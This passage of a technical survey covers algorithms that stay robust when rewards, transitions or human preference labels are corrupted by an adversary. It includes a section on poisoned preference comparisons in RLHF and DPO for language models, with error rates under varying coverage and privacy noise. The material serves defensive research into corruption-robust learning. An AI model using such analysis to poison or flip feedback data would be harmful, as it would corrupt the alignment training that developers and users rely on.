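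Their algorithm also works backwards and subtracts a penalty, but it replaces robust regression with a version of the weighted regression that He and colleagues developed for online bandits. In the earlier one-feature example, 100 false records slightly outweigh 9,900 uncorrupted ones, so ordinary least squares estimates a weight of about −0.005 instead of the true 1.

The algorithm divides each record's influence by

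max(1, u/α),

where α is a constant and u is the record's uncertainty, a measure of how unusual and informative it is compared with the rest of the data. With α = 0.01, the first pass reduces the influence of the 100 records to about 1/7. Their direction now has less support in the data, so their uncertainty rises, and the second pass reduces their influence to about 1/9. The estimated weight is then about 0.81, which has the right sign and is close to the truth.

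An online learner can set each round's weight when the round arrives, but offline, every weight depends on all the others. The algorithm therefore starts with equal weights and recomputes them until no divisor more than doubles in a pass. Ye and colleagues prove that these approximate weights are good enough.

For linear problems, the suboptimality is at most of order

Hd^(3/2)/√n + dζ/n,

up to logarithms. With 100 features, 10,000 one-step episodes and ζ = 50, the second term is 0.5, the same number as in the lower-bound example. In general, setting ζ = εn turns dζ/n into dε. (If episodes have H steps and every corrupted transition uses a full unit, a share ε of all transitions uses εnH.) Ye and colleagues adapt the argument about the rarest pair to prove that no algorithm can improve on the order dζ/n, even if it knows ζ.

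This result requires the learner to know ζ, because α has to shrink in proportion to 1/ζ. It also requires the data to cover every direction about as well as possible, that is, full coverage with ξ of order 1/d. If the data cover only the best policy, a bound still holds, but it contains a coverage coefficient that depends on the weights and therefore on ζ.

Ye and colleagues present dζ/n as an improvement on the √ε rate, which is for partial coverage. Under full coverage, the bound for robust value iteration is already linear in ε. Their real advances are that the analysis extends to nonlinear models, such as neural networks rich enough to represent the true values, and that a budget counts small changes as small. If an adversary adds 0.01 to every reward in a one-step problem, the corruption term is only 0.01d, whereas the corrupted share is 100%, which leaves no guarantee. However, their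 adversary can't falsify the recorded states and actions after the fact, and the bound gives no useful guarantee when false rewards are enormous.

Budgets are therefore useful in offline learning too. The offline guarantee depends on ζ only through ζ/n. If the total corruption stays at 50 while the dataset grows from 10,000 to a million episodes, the corruption term in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.005. The learner can't bring this about, but a hospital might by pooling its log with those of other hospitals.

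Ye and colleagues also tested a practical version on offline datasets for three simulated robots, with random or adversarial changes to either the rewards or the transitions. It trains ten neural networks to estimate values and uses the disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. It averaged a return of 2,213 over the 12 combinations of robot and attack, compared with 1,084 for the same method without the weights and about 600 for two other methods. It had the highest return in 11 of the 12 combinations.

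One robot, Halfcheetah, accounts for about two thirds of the reported average improvement of 104%. The improvement on the other two robots together is about 53%. Returns also varied widely between the ten random seeds, with a standard deviation larger than the mean in one case. In the experiments, α was tuned instead of calculated from a known ζ, and a learner with only corrupted data may find it hard to tell which value is best.

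### Corrupted preferences

For some tasks, nobody can write down a numerical reward. Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead. They show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model on these choices. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that people prefer an answer with reward r₁ to one with reward r₀ with probability 1/(1 + e^(r₀ − r₁)). If an adversary can change only these choices, each change is a flip, so a budget of C flips is the same limit as a corrupted share ε = C/N of the N comparisons.

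*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who inspects N comparisons between pairs of episodes and may alter up to εN of them, changing the recorded features of the episodes as well as the labels. The learner first estimates the reward function by repeatedly fitting it to the comparisons it has kept, then keeping the share 1 − ε that the new fit explains best. Under full coverage, it passes this estimate to a robust offline method, such as robust value iteration. Under partial coverage, it builds a set of plausible reward functions around the estimate and looks for a policy that does well even under the least favourable of them.

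The table shows how the loss depends on ε, leaving out constants and the size of the problem.

| Coverage | Order of the loss | At ε = 0.01 | Runs of the robust offline method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full coverage ξ | ε × exp(√log(1/ε)) | 0.086 | 1 |
| Relative condition number | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | order H^(3/2)·d⁵/ε³ |
| Generalized coverage ratio ν | √ε | 0.1 | order 1/(εν) |

Mandal and colleagues write the first rate as ε^(1−o(1)) because it approaches ε as ε goes to zero, but at 1% corruption this rate is barely better than √ε. The advantage becomes clear only at much smaller shares, such as ε = 0.0001, where the first rate is about 0.002 and √ε is 0.01.

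The second rate is worse because the learner knows the value of each candidate reward function only to within an error of order √ε. It has to infer the search direction from these values, and the final loss is on the order of the square root of that error. With ten features and ε = 0.01, the search would also need on the order of 10¹¹ runs of the offline method, even for one-step problems. For the third result, Mandal and colleagues built an offline method that also returns the search direction. The generalized coverage ratio isn't directly comparable with the relative condition number, so neither of the last two results replaces the other.

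Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, obtain better rates with a simpler algorithm when the adversary changes only labels. They treat each prompt and its answers as a one-step problem with linear rewards, which reduces learning from preferences to logistic regression. The loss due to corruption is then of order ε/ξ under full coverage and √ε under partial coverage. They conjecture that the ε/ξ rate is optimal.

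Both rates include a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. If one answer's reward is higher by 5, people choose it 99.3% of the time, so it takes many comparisons to learn whether the difference is 5 or 6. For rewards of this size the factor is about 150. An earlier version of the full-coverage bound of Mandal and colleagues lacked this factor, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to an error in the proof. The theorem in the July 2026 version has an exponential factor.

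The same analysis covers direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to the preferences without first learning a reward function. The dependence on ε is the same, but DPO needs data that cover every policy it might choose, while RLHF with a pessimistic choice of policy needs data that cover only the policy it is compared with.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends learning from corrupted preferences to several agents. It assumes strong contamination and measures error by how much any agent could gain by changing only its own policy. This gain is of order ε^(1−o(1)) when the data cover all relevant policies, and of order √ε when they cover only an equilibrium and single-agent deviations from it. The algorithms that achieve these two rates need an impractical amount of computation. A faster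 algorithm achieves √ε for a weaker kind of equilibrium.

### Private labels

Preferences can reveal personal information, so a platform may add noise to each label before storing it. In randomized response, the platform keeps a label with probability eᵖ/(1 + eᵖ) and flips it otherwise, where a smaller p gives more privacy. At p = 1 it keeps about 73% of the labels. If the two possible labels are +1 and −1, this shrinks their average by a factor of

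c = (eᵖ + 1)/(eᵖ − 1),

or about 2.16. The learner can multiply by c to undo the shrinkage.

Zhou and colleagues find that corruption does more harm after randomized response than before it. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A, so that the average label is 0.2, and an adversary flips 1% of the labels from A to B. This lowers the average by 0.02. If the adversary acts first, randomized response shrinks the average, including the effect of the false labels, and the learner's correction restores it to about 0.18. If the adversary acts on the noisy labels, the average has already shrunk to 0.092. The flips lower it to 0.072, and the correction turns this into 0.157. The error is then 0.043, more than double the 0.02 in the first case.

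In Zhou and colleagues' upper bounds, corruption after the privacy step multiplies the corruption term by c, giving cε/ξ under full coverage and c√ε under partial coverage. They expect the factor c to be necessary under full coverage, where it agrees with known results for estimating a mean, but think √c may be enough under partial coverage.

The concurrent paper *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses Huber contamination of the labels and allows general, nonlinear policies. It changes DPO in two ways. It strengthens the penalty for departing from the policy that produced the data, so that the data need to cover only the comparison policy. It also replaces the usual logarithmic loss with the squared error of the predicted probability. If a model gives answer A a 99.9% chance and a false label favours B, the logarithmic loss is 6.9 and has no upper limit as the model becomes more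 confident, while the squared error can't exceed 1.

The loss due to corruption is of order √ε if the corruption comes before the privacy step and √(cε) if it comes after. If a trusted party holds the raw data and only the final policy has to protect privacy, the losses from privacy and corruption add up, but the algorithm for that case is computationally impractical.

These √ε rates were derived without using the fact that Huber contamination corrupts labels at random. Zhou and colleagues believe that using it could reduce the squared prediction error from order ε to order ε², which would make the loss proportional to ε. Chen and colleagues proved an error bound of about that order for linear regression with randomly located corruption, even when important cases are rare in the data.

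## Whether the learner must know how much is corrupted

Some algorithms need C or ε, or an upper bound on it, as an input. Agnostic algorithms don't, although their losses still depend on how much corruption occurs. BARBAR, the multi-layer race and Tsallis-INF are agnostic, while elimination with confidence intervals widened by C/n is not. Whether an agnostic algorithm can do well depends more on whether the learner can collect more data, what the adversary sees, and what the learner must guarantee than on whether corruption is measured as a total or a fraction.

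### Why fresh samples can replace a known budget

An adversary must keep using its budget to hide the better arm. Once the budget runs out, new rewards reflect the arm's true quality again. A learner that still tries both arms then returns to the better one, without estimating C or identifying the false rewards.

This works only if the learner keeps sampling the arm that looks worse. A learner with low regret rarely does this, and an adversary who sees each choice can exploit that.

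### When the adversary sees each choice

Bogunovic and colleagues study a two-armed bandit in which the algorithm doesn't know the corruption budget C and the adversary sees each choice before corrupting the reward. They prove that if an algorithm guarantees regret of at most R₀ without corruption, with probability at least 1 − δ, and R₀ is at most T/16, then a budget of C = 2R₀ is enough to make its regret proportional to T on some problem, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

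Suppose a learner's regret in the two-arm example is at most 1,000 over a million rounds without corruption. It can play arm B at most 10,000 times, since each pull adds 0.1 to its regret. Now suppose arm B is actually the better arm and pays 1 with probability 0.7. Whenever the learner plays B and would receive a 1, the adversary changes it to 0 with probability 2/7. Arm B then appears to pay 1 with probability 0.5, as in the original example, so the learner again plays it at most 10,000 times. The adversary uses at most about 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,000 units of corruption. The learner loses 0.1 in each of the other rounds, of which there are at least 990,000, so its regret is at least 99,000.

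A learner whose regret without corruption is only 200 would be even easier to fool, because the adversary would need about 400 units. By contrast, a learner that always alternates between the arms has a regret of 50,000 without corruption, and hiding arm B from it would take about 100,000 units.

The attack also needs far more corruption if the adversary must act before the learner draws its arm. If the learner picks the 10,000 rounds for arm B at random, the adversary must corrupt B's reward in all one million rounds, which takes about 200,000 units of corruption. This is why BARBAR can have both low regret without corruption and an additive term for an unknown C.

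Bogunovic and colleagues use their result to study regret bounds of the form R₀ + f(C) × log T. The best possible R₀ is of order √T, so f(C) must be nearly of order T once C reaches about √T. A function of C alone therefore has to grow about as fast as C². Their own algorithm for linear bandits, with d features and k arms, has regret of order

√(dT log(k/δ)) + d^(3/2)·C·log T

when it knows C, and an extra C² when it doesn't. The agnostic version widens its confidence intervals most in the early, short epochs, where a small amount of corruption can do the most damage. It may still drop the best arm, but only when a nearly equal one remains. They prove this bound for C up to √T/(4d(log log d + 18) log T), which for two features and a million rounds is only about 0.5.

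A learner can also pick a figure Γ in advance and run the version for a known budget as if C were Γ. This protects it against any corruption up to Γ, but adds regret of about Γ even when there is no corruption, ignoring logarithms and factors of d. With Γ = √T, the total regret stays of order √T. The same approach works with the bound of d√T + dC that He and colleagues proved for a known C. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000. A learner willing to accept regret of order T^(3/4), or about 32,000, could set Γ at about that level.

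No algorithm can do much better than this, because the 2R₀ limit applies however the learner chooses arms. The regret the learner accepts on clean data determines how much unknown corruption it can withstand.

There is an exception when the learner gets useful information whatever it plays. Bogunovic and colleagues show that in a contextual linear bandit whose contexts vary enough to make deliberate exploration unnecessary, a greedy algorithm has a nearly optimal additive corruption term without knowing C. Natural policy gradient doesn't need to know ε either, even though its adversary sees every action. However, it relies on starting states that cover the important cases, and its goal is a good final policy instead of low regret.

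### A fixed log that may be clean

Suppose an offline learner has a log of 10,000 records, of which 2,000 are from arm 1 and 8,000 from arm 2. Rewards are 0 or 1, and they average 0.75 for arm 1 and 0.5 for arm 2. There are two possible explanations:

- The log is clean, and arm 1 really has a mean of 0.75.
- Arm 1 has a mean of 0.25, so about 500 of its 2,000 rewards were originally 1. An adversary who can alter 10% of the log has changed 1,000 of its zeros to ones.

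A learner that assumes the log is clean chooses arm 1, which loses 0.25 if the log is corrupted. A learner that allows for 10% corruption chooses arm 2 because arm 1's mean may be as low as 0.25, but this choice loses 0.25 if the log is clean. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would still fit both a clean log and a corrupted one.

Zhang and colleagues prove a formal version of this dilemma. Suppose an offline algorithm's suboptimality goes to zero on clean datasets as they grow. Then for any ε up to 1/2, there is a problem in which an adversary who can replace a share ε of the records makes the algorithm's suboptimality at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/4. This holds even if the algorithm is told that the corrupted share is either zero or exactly ε, but not which.

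The theorem assumes only partial coverage, meaning that the relative condition number κ of the comparison policy is finite. The loss of 1/2 arises when arm 1's share of the log is as small as ε. With ε = 0.01, arm 1 has 100 of the 10,000 records, all showing a reward of 1. Either arm 1 always gives a reward of 1, or it always gives 0 and the adversary has changed all 100 records. Arm 2 averages 0.5 in either case, so a learner that chooses arm 1 based on the log loses 0.5 if the records were corrupted.

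That loss is large given how well the log covers the right choice. Arm 2 makes up 99% of the records, so κ for always choosing it is about 1.01. A learner that knows ε has a guarantee of order √(κε), or about 0.1, ignoring constants and the size of the problem. It subtracts a large penalty from arm 1 and chooses arm 2.

Under full coverage, robust value iteration doesn't need ε if its regression method doesn't need it. This is consistent with the theorem because the full-coverage guarantee depends on the rarest arm's share of the log, ξ. In the example, ξ = 0.01, so ε/ξ = 1, and a guarantee of that order permits the loss of 0.5. The ambiguity about arm 1 therefore remains under full coverage, and the guarantee is useful only when every arm has far more data than the adversary can alter.

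Zhang and colleagues point out that their construction fails online, because the learner can try both arms equally often. With 5,000 new pulls of each arm and 1% corruption, the adversary can alter at most 100 rewards. Even if all 100 are from arm 1, the arm's average changes by only 0.02, so the learner can easily tell whether its true reward is 1 or 0.

### Finding the best arm without being able to confirm it

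The learner also seems able to run successive elimination without knowing the contamination fraction ε. In the general version by Altschuler and colleagues, the threshold for dropping an arm depends on the number of rounds, the number of arms and δ, but not on ε.

The version for medians does use ε, or an upper bound ε₀, but only to decide how many samples to take before trusting a median. That number is

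2 / (t − ε₀/(2(1 − ε₀)))²

times a logarithmic factor, where the slope condition must hold for the share t of rewards on either side of the median. For t = 0.4, the expression is about 17 at ε₀ = 0.1 and 58 at ε₀ = 0.3, so a cautious bound costs little. The learner also needs the shape constant B and a bound on the spread m₂, which Altschuler and colleagues describe as hard or even impossible to estimate in practice.

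The learner can't tell from the rewards alone whether the effective gaps are positive. In the two-arm example, contamination at ε = 0.1 can reverse the apparent order of the arms. When this happens, elimination based on averages selects arm B with high confidence, just as it should if the data were clean and arm B were better.

The learner may not be able to infer ε from the rewards either. Contamination can widen a uniform arm's range so that the arm looks exactly like a clean one with that wider range, and no statistical test can distinguish the two.

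A learner that knows the shape and spread of the true rewards can at least calculate how much contamination it would take to change its answer. Suppose two arms have true rewards distributed uniformly over intervals of width 2, and their observed medians differ by 0.3. Huber contamination can change that difference by at most 2ε/(1 − ε), so it can reverse the order only if ε is above about 0.13. Someone who knows how the data were collected can then judge whether contamination above 13% is plausible.

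### Fair treatment in every round

A learner that minimizes regret can make up for early mistakes, but some applications have requirements that must hold throughout the run. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, study platforms that choose which creator, seller or advertiser to show each visitor. They allow one arm a higher chance of selection than another only if its true expected reward for that visitor is higher. With probability at least 1 − 1/T, this condition must hold in every round and for every possible kind of visitor.

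Their algorithm links arms whose estimated rewards are too close to rank reliably, groups arms connected by a chain of links, and chooses uniformly at random from the top group. For linear rewards, this raises the best possible regret from order log T to order log²T. With a corruption budget C, their robust version has regret of order log²T + C, which they prove is optimal.

Low regret doesn't guarantee fairness. If two creators are equally good, a platform loses nothing by showing one 90% of the time, but the other loses most of the audience. Zhang and Wang show that an attack whose budget doesn't grow with T, apart from logarithmic factors, can cause a number of unfair decisions proportional to T without changing the order of regret.

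The robust version therefore explores more and requires larger differences before it favours an arm. Zhang and Wang say the platform must set both the amount of exploration and the required difference according to how much manipulation it expects. An agnostic algorithm that corrected a false ranking later wouldn't be enough, because the unfair treatment would already have happened.

### Limited resources, with and without a bound

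*Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner whose actions use up limited resources, such as an advertising allowance. An adversary can falsify both the reward and the recorded consumption. If an expensive advertisement repeatedly appears cheap, the learner will favour it and may overspend without noticing. The corruption budget adds up the changes to rewards and to consumption, using a price factor to convert consumption into reward units.

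Their first algorithm, ROPD, receives an upper bound Γ on this total and widens its confidence intervals to match. Their second, Shared-Grid, receives no bound. It computes a recommended action for each of the candidate values 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a master algorithm learns which recommendations work best. All candidates use the same data and estimates, because separate learners would need records of actions that nobody took. The adversary must fix the corruption before the learner draws its action, so the limit of Bogunovic and colleagues doesn't apply.

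When the data for each action are informative enough, ROPD has regret of order √T + Γ. Shared-Grid achieves a similar rate if the learner also plays the candidates' recommendations often enough, but the master algorithm adds a large amount of regret.

Wang and colleagues tested both algorithms on a simulated problem with three actions, two resources and 20 features, three of which mattered. The attack targeted one action in situations where it was the best choice. Each attack lowered the reward by 0.2 and raised the recorded use of each resource by 0.1, which counted as 0.4 units of corruption. Each result averages 20 runs, and the comparison method does not account for corruption.

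| | Bound supplied (ROPD) | No bound supplied (Shared-Grid) |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Highest corruption level | 400 | 4,000 |
| Measure | regret as a share of the best possible reward | increase in that share compared with the same method on clean data |
| Robust method at the highest level | 1.33% | 1.31 percentage points |
| Comparison method at the highest level | 2.01% | 2.57 percentage points |

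The two columns can't show how much knowing a bound on the corruption helps, because the runs differ in length, corruption and the measure used. Shared-Grid's column also leaves out its regret on clean data, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that its total regret is lower than the comparison method's. In theory, the regret from the master algorithm could be very large. For 80,000 rounds and a failure probability of 1%, their formula gives about 100,000, roughly twice the best possible total reward of 49,800.

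Most of ROPD's 0.67-percentage-point advantage in the table is already present on clean data. There, its regret is 0.76% with a supplied bound of zero but only about 0.18% with a bound of 400, so the wider intervals evidently help even without an attack. Corruption adds 1.15 percentage points to ROPD's regret and 1.25 to the comparison method's, so greater resistance to the attack accounts for only about 0.1 points of the advantage.

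Both algorithms keep recorded consumption within the limit, but true consumption can exceed it by as much as the adversary hides. In a separate test, the largest attack falsified about 364 units of consumption on average, and true consumption exceeded the limit by about 361. A company that must never exceed the limit has to keep a reserve at least as large as the possible false consumption, so it needs a bound on that amount in advance even if its learning algorithm doesn't need one.

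### Estimating a total or a rate

Altschuler and colleagues note that robust statistics commonly assumes a known upper bound on ε. Wang and colleagues point out that a learner can't calculate the total corruption without seeing the clean outcomes. In practice, evidence for either quantity therefore has to come from outside the observed rewards.

For ordinary recording errors, a rate is easier to estimate. A clinic could compare 500 randomly chosen records with the original measurements. If five were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 2.3%. The clinic could reasonably apply this rate to future records as long as its procedures stayed the same. The rate can also be converted to a total for a finished dataset. With 10,000 records, the upper limit of 2.3% corresponds to 230 errors.

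An audit is less informative about a deliberate attacker, who may wait until it is over. A limit on the attacker's resources may be better evidence. If a platform accepts one rating per verified account and has reason to believe that a competitor controls at most 200 accounts, the competitor can submit at most 200 false ratings, however long the learner runs. For ratings between 0 and 1, that gives C = 200. The contamination fraction would depend on how many honest people rate the same items.

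The learner also can't tell from an overall rate where the false records are. In the log with 2,000 records from arm 1, 10% corruption could make half of that arm's records false. An auditor who checks ten records drawn from the whole log has a 35% chance of finding no false ones. If half of arm 1's records are false and all ten come from that arm, the chance is about 0.1%. A small audit of the records that determine the decision can therefore resolve uncertainty that would remain even with a much larger log.
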